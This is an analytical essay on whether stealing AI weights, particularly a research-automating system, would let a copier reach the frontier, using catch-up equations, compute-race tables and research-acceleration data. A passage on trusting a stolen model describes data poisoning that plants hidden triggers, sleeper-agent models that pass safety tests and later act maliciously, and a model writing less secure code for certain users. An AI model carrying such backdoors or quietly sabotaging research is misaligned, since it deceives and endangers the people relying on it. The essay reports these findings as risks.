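Open weights are the closest public equivalent to stolen ones. Anyone can download them, run the model and train it further. If having the weights were enough to make a developer's progress compound, some of those who downloaded them should have caught up with the leading developers.

Many people have built on open models. DeepSeek and the Shanghai researchers both started from Alibaba's Qwen models, and Olmo 3's developers also used distillation. The Chinese Commerce Ministry says nearly 200 US startups urged their government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

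There is no public sign that copying has brought any AI developer to the frontier. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index of capability, which combines many benchmarks. The difference was about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

This test is somewhat biased against finding that weights could compound. The open models were already behind the frontier when their developers released them, whereas a thief might take the newest model. Most people who download weights also have far too little compute to train a leading model, even if they start from a good one. Some of the models may have been too weak to contribute much to AI research.

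In another way the test is generous to copiers, because developers of open models often publish their training methods too, which a thief who took only the weights would not get. Overall, access to a good but slightly outdated model does not seem to have been enough to bring a developer with little compute to the frontier.

### How far behind are Chinese models now?

In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between US and Chinese AI at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. The newspaper is state-owned, but other sources have published similar figures. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in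 the spring, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). These figures come from different measures, so they should not be read as a single trend.

Percentages like these can make a gap look smaller than it is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives March 2026 ratings from the Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503 and Alibaba's had 1,449, a difference of less than 4 percent. But only the difference in points matters in Arena ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the percentage without changing anything about the models. A 54-point lead means people should prefer Anthropic's model about 58 percent of the time.

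The gap is easier to interpret in months than in percentages. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. In July 2026, Chris McGuire, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated the gap at six to eight months in the council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The gap in months may therefore have changed little, even though the percentages fell.

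Kimi K3 came out two weeks before McGuire's estimate, and people disagreed about what it meant. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took it as proof that China could close the gap quickly. But British and American government institutes tested the model's hacking abilities and found them well below those of the latest leading models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In *Import AI 465* (2026), Jack Clark suggests that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but are sometimes worse at applying their abilities to new problems. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge, but the models distilled from R1 also did worse on harder tests.

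The gap is smaller in some skills than in others. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, had suggested by April 2026 that the overall gap might be widening. Two months later, his company's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for programming tasks that a model carries out largely on its own.

A steady lag of about seven months fits the catch-up equation's prediction for a copier whose m is lower than g, but the lag doesn't show how much of the copier's progress comes from m and how much from p.

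Cutting off the supply of outputs to copy would help separate the two. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, expects distilled models to lose ground as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). So far the companies have not cut off the supply completely. Anthropic says that when it bans one fraudulent account, another takes its place.

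A slowdown at the frontier could also show whether a copier can advance on its own. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the abilities China develops itself from those it gets from the United States, and ask what would happen to the gap if American companies deliberately slowed down. In the equation, if the frontier stopped moving, a copier with no research of its own would catch up and then stop, while one with a positive m would go past it.

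## Which historical limits would a stolen AI researcher remove?

A copier that stole an AI that automates research might keep making progress even if the frontier stopped advancing, because the stolen system could continue doing research. How well it did so would depend partly on what else the copier obtained with the weights.

### What the weights contain

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, treats model weights as the combined result of the compute, data and improvements in method that make training expensive. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million training GPT-4, and Google spent nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights can run the model without repeating the training. They still need suitable computers and the architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights. The structure of the weights may reveal the architecture.

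The weights therefore hold the benefit of the developer's work, but mostly not a record of how anyone did it.

| What the original developer has | Does a copy of the weights include it? |
|---|---|
| The model's abilities | Yes |
| The architecture | Mostly |
| Training methods | Mostly not |
| Training data and practice problems | No, though the model has learned from them |
| Records of experiments, including failed ones | No |
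| Software for running the model and giving it tools | No |
| Chips, and people who can operate them | No |

Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that weights alone would teach a rival little about AI research, because they reveal the architecture "but not much else". One of the two exceptions Banerjee makes is a model trained on the developer's internal documents, which might be able to describe some of the developer's secret methods. A reader of the essay doubted this, because today's leading models don't describe how their developers trained them, and those details are probably not in their training data.

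The other exception is an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. Banerjee suggests that if such a model made OpenAI's research five times faster, a thief could use it to make its own research five times faster too. The 2025 Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* also describes models built to automate AI research as especially valuable targets. It hardly matters that a thief can learn little from the weights, because the thief can use the model without learning anything from them.

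Banerjee's fivefold figure is only an example, and it assumes that the whole speed-up would move with the weights. At OpenAI, the model would work with OpenAI's researchers, software, records and chips. A thief would have to replace all of them, and the factors that held back earlier copiers show where that might be difficult.

### Learning with help from the stolen system

Companies without the right background knowledge can't make much use of outside knowledge. An AI that automates research already has a lot of that background. Its holder could ask it to explain a paper in almost any major language, write the code and run the experiment. When Shimazu Nariakira wanted to use an English book on cotton spinning, the translation alone took a year.

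AI systems are already good at one basic part of this work, which is reproducing a paper's findings from its original code and data. According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of its own research, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time on CORE-Bench, a test of this skill, in 2024 and had practically mastered it fifteen months later. But rerunning code is much easier than rebuilding a method from a description, and a thief trying to reproduce a rival's unpublished method would have no code to rerun.

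AI systems can also solve problems that no paper covers. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a few lines of text and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. This work would normally have taken two or three days. Anyone setting up an unfamiliar model on unfamiliar equipment would probably run into many faults like this.

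The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a broader version of this argument in early 2025, in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*. Greenblatt expected rivals to steal the first models that could replace human experts. After that, the differences between countries would come mainly from their compute, how long they took to adapt to a stolen model and how well they used it. Greenblatt thought compute would matter most, particularly because the AI systems could speed up work on the other two.

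The holder of a stolen system could use it to study everything that rivals publish, as well as the stolen model itself. The system could therefore raise both p and m in the catch-up equation.

The holder would still need people who can tell good work from bad. On Anthropic's most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of sessions in May 2026, up from 26 percent six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged the results, so the figures may be too high. Experienced engineers have a good chance of recognising the failures. A holder with few experts might miss them and spend months building on a mistake.

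Cohen and Levinthal thought a company could gain only so much by hiring, because new researchers also have to learn its own products and routines. A stolen system would know nothing about its holder's code or equipment at first, but it could read the holder's documents in hours, while a new employee might need months. So this part of the limit would shrink too, provided the holder had written that knowledge down.

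### Know-how in the weights and in the files

Training gives a model skills that no one has written down as rules, and a copy of the weights has exactly the same skills. None of the earlier copiers could copy skills this way. The documents Klaus Fuchs gave to Soviet intelligence did not include the skills of the Los Alamos staff, and Samuel Slater had to cross the Atlantic to bring his.

A thief with a model's weights would get some considerable skills without ever working beside the people who developed them. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program run four times faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

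But a thief would also want to know how to train the next model, and a stolen system might have to work that out. Anthropic tested something similar by having Claude Mythos Preview try to rediscover an unpublished machine-learning result, according to a summary by hugobowne. The model competently formed hypotheses, tested them and fixed its own failures, but it missed the final insight.

The model had little time, so it might have succeeded with more, and Anthropic's models have improved since then. On the other hand, the problem may have been unusually suitable for AI, because the model could check its results quickly and easily, whereas many of the methods behind a leading model show their value only in large, slow training runs. A thief would have the advantage of knowing that the unknown method works, because the stolen model proves it. Soviet physicists had the same advantage after 1945.

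Companies are also writing down more of what their staff know. Lohn's April testimony to a US congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), gives the example of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Building one is hard even with stolen designs, and keeping it running takes decades of experience that used to exist only in engineers' heads. AI agents work better with plenty of information, so companies that use them are putting this kind of experience into digital records. Lohn argues that hackers can therefore steal a growing share of an organisation's know-how.

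According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic measured how much of its research AI was doing by collecting about 15,000 research and development tasks from its work logs, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories. An organisation that can describe its research in this much detail from its own files has much less tacit knowledge than the laboratories that built the TEA laser.

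These records are separate from the weights, however. If Lohn is right, a company's files are more valuable to steal, but a thief who has only the model gets little of that value. The exception is again a model the developer has trained on those files.

Anthropic evidently thinks the information outside its weights is valuable. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the company's research between August and October 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can't tell whether this was know-how about training or figures that would help competitors plan. But Anthropic's competitors already have good models, so the company must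 believe they could still learn something from its records.

### Who chooses the experiments?

Research judgement may be the hardest kind of know-how to copy, partly because AI systems don't yet have enough of it. Anthropic says people are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

Anthropic asked Claude agents to investigate whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0 percent, the weak model's own performance, to 100 percent, what the strong model could achieve if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in roughly a week. The agents reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour.

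The agents proposed and ran every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to models the size Anthropic sells. A thief would have to find problems worth solving at full scale.

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real investigations when one of its researchers had made a poor choice about what to do next. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the investigation had ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. The increase suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but the figures don't show that it is better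 than the researchers', because Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

A little human work can still matter a great deal. Suppose a project takes a leading company 100 days, including 10 days of choosing what to do. A less experienced rival takes twice as long at every step, so it needs 200 days, including 20 of choosing. If both get the same AI system, which does everything except the choosing in nine days, the leader needs 19 days and the rival needs 29. The rival then takes only about one and a half times as long as the leader.

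If the system becomes another ten times faster, the leader needs 10.9 days and the rival 20.9. The rival again takes nearly twice as long, because almost all the remaining time is spent on human choices. Stealing a system that can't choose its own research directions therefore helps most while it still has a lot of other work to speed up. Once the system can also choose well, the difference in human judgement matters much less.

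Running the hardware also takes know-how. Claude can find a bad setting in a large group of computers, but someone has to build the data centre, replace broken parts and keep the power on. The holder also has to organise the research, for example by deciding which teams get scarce chips. A stolen system might give good advice about this, but managers would have to be willing to follow it.

### Running a model that someone else trained

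A thief with stolen weights might face a milder form of the lock-in that kept Soviet computer makers following IBM. The original developer has usually adapted the model to particular chips and written software to run many copies at once. The weights are only numbers, so the thief could run them on other chips, but would have to rewrite much of that software and might get worse performance.

Rewriting software is one of the things AI systems do best, so a stolen system could help remove this obstacle. In the earlier example, a computing centre could save 700,000 roubles by switching to a better machine, but would have to spend 800,000 converting eight years of programs. If AI cut the conversion cost by three-quarters, to 200,000 roubles, the switch would save the centre 500,000 roubles overall.

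The chips themselves are harder to replace. Smugglers have brought billions of dollars' worth of restricted American AI chips into China, but Lohn says the Chinese government prefers to promote domestic chips even if this causes near-term shortages. The United States relaxed its export controls in late 2025, but in April 2026 the US commerce secretary told the Senate that China had bought none of the newly permitted chips. Lohn suggests that Chinese leaders may fear relying on technology that the United States could cut off in a crisis.

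China is accepting worse hardware now to depend less on foreigners later, which is almost the opposite of the Soviet decision to follow IBM. A stolen model that worked well only on American chips would make China's policy harder to maintain.

The holder would also have to decide how far to trust the model. Lohn mentions research in which as few as 250 documents in the training data gave a model a hidden trigger. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, found that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when told that the user was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. *The Cipher Brief*'s article describes experimental "sleeper agent" models that passed safety tests but later behaved maliciously. Banerjee adds that a developer could train its model to react to a secret phrase, so that the developer could recognise a stolen copy.

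Earlier thieves also risked stealing sabotaged technology, as East Germany did with a chip-making machine. Tupolev's engineers could take a B-29 apart and examine every piece, but no one can yet inspect a model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour. Sabotage would be especially hard to notice in research, because many experiments fail anyway.

A cautious holder of a stolen AI system would want skilled people to check its work, which would slow the research. Distrust could do harm even if the model were safe. A secretive government might distrust an unusually helpful AI system, just as the Stasi distrusted a supplier who seemed too reliable. Lock-in to the owner's software would probably matter less than it did for the Soviet computer makers, but distrust might matter more.

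### What would happen to the holder's own researchers?

Stolen designs crowded out East German research, but with a stolen AI that automates research, the holder's researchers could do less while the total amount of research increased, because the AI would do the work instead. In the catch-up equation, m would therefore rise despite the fall in human research.

The holder would also be hard to cut off, because the weights keep working as long as it has computers to run them. It would run into trouble later if it needed its researchers' judgement to choose a new direction or check a suspicious result and they were out of practice.

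Anthropic employees, who have had early access to such systems, have given some hints of how this could happen. One had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A third said that asking Claude for help is faster than asking a colleague, but that each such request is "a lost bid for human collaboration". These are only a few remarks, and none shows that anyone's research has got worse. The last one is still worrying, because scientists passed on the skill of building a TEA laser through this kind of personal contact.

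Anthropic also has evidence that AI helps people do more work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of software error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so without Claude no one would have done it. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the typical respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

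Claude and Anthropic's researchers therefore seem to be complements for now, like bought technology and in-house research in the Chinese companies that Hu, Jefferson and Qian studied. But Anthropic has to develop its own next model, which gives it a strong reason to keep good researchers. A thief that expected to steal the next model too would have less reason to keep its own. Banerjee is unsure, but thinks developers might tighten security so much after one theft that the thief couldn't steal again. If so, a thief that understood this would invest in its own researchers.

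The holder could also use the system to tutor every junior researcher. The system would remain available indefinitely, unlike the Soviet experts at the Chinese steel plants, who had to go home. No one has tested whether people who learn this way become good independent researchers or just become good at asking the system for answers. The result would probably depend on what managers reward, as it did in East Germany and Japan.

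### How much research AI does now

All of this depends on how close present systems are to automating research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Work counts as AI-led when the system does most of it from a broad instruction and people only supervise. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

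To produce the estimate, one copy of Claude studied how people and AI carried out each task, and another decided how automated the task was. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, both copies could make the same mistake. The estimate also measures how much work AI led rather than how much that work was worth, and people may still lead the most important tasks.

Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account of its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report, reported that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company had seen no significant acceleration in its AI progress, although AI was writing most of its code. In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief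 credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

These statements conflict less than they seem. *The News International* uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so people may still be heavily involved. Anthropic's 26 percent also includes work that people supervised, so some of it might well fall within Google's 88 percent. The more interesting disagreement is about whether this help has sped up progress.

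METR's study of Anthropic is the best outside evidence on that question. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. METR's staff had not expected to find a large acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which makes wishful thinking less likely.

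The size of the acceleration is still uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), METR offered two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

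If the central estimates are right, the pace of progress doubled from 1 to 2, and additional help from AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without that help the pace would have been 1.2, so it made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The full effect of AI is probably a little larger, because Anthropic was already using some AI during the earlier period.

A thief could not count on the same benefit. According to Globaia, METR found that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Systems like this multiply the research people already do. In the catch-up equation, the thief's new m would be its old m times some number, so a thief that does little research would gain little.

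The table uses the earlier example, in which p is 0.10 and g is 0.20. One copier starts with m at 0.05 and the other with m at 0.01. For simplicity, the stolen system changes only m.

| How much the system multiplies the copier's research | Long-run level, stronger researcher | Long-run level, weaker researcher |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40% of the frontier | 34% |
| 1.7 times | 46% | 35% |
| 3 times | 67% | 37% |
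| 4 times | 100% | 38% |
| 5 times | Overtakes the frontier | 40% |

With a multiplier like the one at Anthropic, neither copier comes close to the frontier. With a multiplier of five, as in Banerjee's example, the stronger copier overtakes the frontier, while the weaker one only reaches the stronger one's starting level. These figures favor the thief because they leave out any speedup of the frontier from the original developer's own use of the system.

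A fully autonomous system would do research itself instead of multiplying the work of human researchers. A holder with hardly any researchers might then gain almost as much as one with hundreds, if it had enough compute. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any of the work that Anthropic measured in August 2026.

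## Could the thief catch up, or would the gap grow?

Suppose a later AI system can do AI research entirely on its own, and a thief copies it on the day it is finished. The thief and the developer then have the same software, and each can use it to develop something better. An ordinary one-off copy falls further behind as newer systems come out, but this copy would improve itself. Whether it improved fast enough to keep up with the developer's would depend mainly on how much compute the thief had and how much each improvement helped to find the next one.

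### The software feedback loop

Economists often describe research with an equation like this one:

dS/dt = k R^a S^(1−b)

The symbols are:

- S, the level of software, meaning how much useful work an AI system does with a given amount of compute;
- R, the amount of research going on;
- k, a constant that sets the overall pace;
- a, which measures how much faster progress becomes when more research happens at once (here it is an exponent, not the copier's relative level);
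- b, which measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

The exponent a is usually below one, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

While people do the research, R grows only when companies hire more of them. Once AI does it, R = C × S, where C is compute. If software gets twice as good, the same chips do twice as much research. Putting this into the equation and dividing by S gives the growth rate of software:

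k C^a S^(a−b)

The outcome depends on the returns to research, r = a/b, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If a is 0.5 and b is 1, then r is 0.5, and the growth rate halves each time efficiency quadruples. With the same a, if b is 0.5, then r is 1 and efficiency grows at a constant rate. If b is about 0.42, then r is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 6 percent.

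When r is above one, the equation eventually predicts infinitely good software, so it must stop being accurate at some point. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that r falls as software approaches a limit. They guess that the limit is between a million and ten quadrillion times the efficiency of the first systems that fully automate AI research.

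### A race with a tenfold gap in compute

If the original developer, or leader, has ten times as much compute as the thief, neither side copies anything after the theft, and a stays at 0.5, the leader's software at first improves √10, or about 3.2, times as fast as the thief's. Anthropic had close to ten times as much compute as two of its Chinese competitors in 2025.

The table shows how many times better the leader's software becomes if it initially improves at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year.

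| Returns to research, r | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 2.9 times | 3.8 times | Tends towards 10 times |
| 1 | 2.0 times | 7.8 times | 31 times | Keeps widening |
| 1.2 | 2.1 times | 12 times | 118 times | Keeps widening |

The tenfold limit in the top row comes from solving the equation with b = 1, which gives

√S(t) = √S(0) + (k/2)√C × t

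After a long time, the starting level hardly matters, and the software level S is proportional to compute. S approaches this limit slowly, so even after ten years the leader's software is only 5.4 times as good as the thief's.

Measured in time, the thief falls further behind even when r is low and the software gap is approaching a fixed size. Whatever the value of r, the thief takes 3.2 times as long as the leader to reach each level of software. An improvement that takes the leader three months takes the thief about nine and a half months, and one that takes the leader two years takes the thief more than six.

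If there is a limit to how good the software can get, the thief's software would eventually catch up, because the leader's would stop improving there. But with a tenth of the compute, the thief could run only a tenth as many copies. It would also reach the limit years after the leader, and a great deal could happen in that time.

All these results are sensitive to a. A tenfold advantage in compute makes the leader only 1.8 times as fast if a is 0.25, but ten times as fast if a is 1.

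### Stealing again, pausing and outspending

A thief that steals the leader's latest system every year can stay much closer. If r is 1, the leader's software is never more than twice as good, because each theft closes the gap again. If r is 1.2, the leader makes more progress between thefts each year, so the gap just before the next theft grows from 2.1-fold in the first year to 3.1-fold in the fifth. In either case the thief still depends on the leader, even though its stolen system does research.

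Less dramatic copying also helps the thief. Suppose that r is 1 and the thief absorbs half of the remaining gap each year from publications, departing employees and distillation. It then settles at 42 percent of the leader's level instead of falling ever further behind. If it absorbs only a tenth of the gap each year, it settles at 13 percent. With r above 1, no fixed rate of absorption is enough to stop the thief from falling further behind, because the leader's growth rate keeps rising.

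If distillation helps the thief as much as quadrupling its compute would, which is within the range Epoch AI guessed for today's companies, the leader would be only 1.6 times as fast as the thief.

If the leader stopped after one year, the thief would need another 2.2 years to catch up. The leader could slow down without losing ground. If it moved half of its compute from improving its system to testing its safety, it would still be 2.2 times as fast as the thief. It would have to divert nine-tenths of its compute before the two were equally fast.

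The same arithmetic favours a thief with more compute than the leader. With four times the leader's compute, the thief improves twice as fast. Even if it needs a year to get the stolen system working, it catches up a year after that and then moves ahead. The weights could therefore be worth more to such a thief than to the owner who spent heavily to develop them.

### Are the returns to research above one?

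No one has observed a system that fully automates AI research, so researchers estimate r from historical data. They compare how fast AI software improved with how fast the number of researchers or the research budget grew.

Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They think there is about a 60 percent chance that such a system would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. They hold compute constant and assume no one pauses for safety or legal reasons. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

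In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) rely on estimates of r from three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed that high and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. If a thief took that long to get its copy working, the leader would by then need only about five weeks to make what used to be a year's progress.

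Other estimates are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists an estimate based on computer chess with a central value of 0.83. Most published ranges include values above and below one, so it is unclear which row of the table is closest to the truth.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) used Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to estimate how strong the feedback loop is now, while AI systems still need human researchers. They calculated that AI progress would start to accelerate on its own if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

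They compared this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in output with a related model, Mythos Preview. If nearly all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point raised output by about 9 percent, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4.

The loop therefore has roughly 60 percent of the strength it needs, and probably less, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. However, the 9 percent figure is an average over more than a year, and they believe the return has been rising. If a thief copied a system like this, neither the thief's software nor the developer's could keep accelerating without more people or compute.

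Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts. AI may be very good at improving one part of the training process, such as the code that runs on the chips, and much worse at improving others. If that code already uses half of the chips' potential, better code can at most double its efficiency. The leader might pull ahead until it used up these easy gains, then slow down while the thief found the same ones.

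### What if research is limited by experiments?

The example so far counts only the compute needed to run AI researchers, but AI research also uses compute to test ideas. A shortage of compute for experiments does little harm if many clever AI researchers can make up for it. Otherwise, adding more researchers soon stops helping.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to find out whether compute can easily replace researchers. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute is an easy substitute, the companies should have responded by buying far more of it per employee.

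Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. A value above one means companies can readily replace one input with the other. A value of zero means they need the two in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

Whitfill and Wu first counted research compute directly and estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58, which suggested that the two were good substitutes. They then counted how many experiments each company could afford to run at close to the size of its largest training runs. Those experiments had become more expensive relative to wages because the largest runs had grown so quickly. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity near zero would make experiments and researchers near-perfect complements.

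The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Being wrong about the ratio would do no harm if it was constant, but changes in it could badly distort the second result. Epoch AI estimates, in a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs, which suggests that the ratio is at least very uncertain.

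If researchers can replace experiments, the race against a thief with little compute goes roughly as in the table, and the gap may widen without limit. If they can't, better software no longer speeds up research for either side. The leader can still run ten times as many experiments of a given size, so the thief stays behind, but the software gap tends towards a limit of 10^r. That limit is 3.2-fold when r is 0.5, tenfold when r is 1 and 16-fold when r is 1.2.

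Davidson and Houlden's model lies between these extremes. Both AI researchers and experiments matter, and each can partly replace the other. A thief with a tenth of the compute would have a tenth as many of each, so it would start with the same handicap as in the example. But each improvement in software would speed up research by less.

Training runs create another delay. Chan and colleagues note that a run can take three months or more. On a tenth of the chips, the same run would take at least 30 months. To avoid that wait, the thief would have to train a smaller model, find a more efficient method, or keep improving the stolen model instead of training a new one.

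### Do the best methods need a lot of compute?

A thief that trained smaller models could also run smaller experiments. If it wanted a model a tenth of the size of the leader's, it could run as many experiments close to that size as the leader could run close to the size of its own model. But the methods it discovered might be less useful than the leader's, because some of the best methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

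Tadepalli describes a study that retrained older AI models with and without later innovations. It accounted for an efficiency gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of that was independent of scale. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme version of this pattern to show what could happen:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of a company's methods and T is its training compute. A company benefits from better methods only until A reaches T. If both sides have excellent methods but the leader has ten times the compute, the leader is 100 times as capable as the thief. Stealing all the leader's algorithmic secrets would then not help a thief that lacked the compute to use them.

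This is probably too pessimistic. The compute used to train frontier models has grown four- or fivefold a year, so a thief with a tenth of the leader's compute has about as much as the leader had a year and a half earlier. The thief could use whatever methods worked well at that scale.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason past methods worked better at large scale. Companies knew that their compute would keep growing, so they had little reason to look for methods that worked well without that growth. A thief would have a strong reason to look for such methods and could use the stolen AI to do it. No one knows how many of these methods exist.

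### A better stolen model may not be the best one to steal

Models based on a single level of software have another weakness. They imply that enough mediocre researchers can do anything a brilliant one can. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would equal Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, the pace of research is limited by how fast people finish the tasks that AI can't do. Improving capability alone spreads the same compute over more and more tasks.

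Suppose the leader and the thief each have 1,000 human researchers. The leader's chips can do the work of another 9,000, and the thief's can do the work of 900. In Tadepalli's model, the leader benefits from a more capable AI until the AI can do 90 percent of research tasks. At that point the leader's total research effort equals that of 10,000 people. The thief stops benefiting at 47 percent, when its total effort equals that of 1,900 people, because its compute is spread so thinly that its human researchers have to help with the automated tasks.

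For such a thief, a model that could do 90 percent of tasks would be no better for research than one that could do 50 percent with the same compute. But a model that did the same tasks with half the compute would raise the thief's total from 1,900 to 2,800. A thief with few skilled people, by contrast, would need a capable model to do the work its staff could not.

Efficiency also seems to be the weaker part of the feedback loop. Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns to research is 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and progress can accelerate on its own only if both are above one. Both were above one in 49 percent of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, though Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so a thief short of compute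 would probably do somewhat worse than these estimates.

### How quickly would the stolen system become outdated?

The leader would keep improving its AI while the thief set up its copy. In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which gives an idea of the current pace. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

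At that rate, the frontier's time horizon grows tenfold in a year. A stolen system that never improved would fall behind like this:

| Time since the theft | Stolen system's time horizon compared with the frontier |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 50% |
| 6 months | 31% |
| 1 year | 10% |
| 2 years | 1% |

The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. If the trend continued for a year, a thief that had stolen one of them would still have a model that could handle about three days of skilled work, while the leader's could handle nearly seven weeks.

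The trend might not continue. Tadepalli cites METR's earlier figures of one doubling every 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and every 131 days since 2023, so the pace has already changed more than once. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, also put recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration on several other measures too, apparently since the release of reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that the acceleration may have been smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

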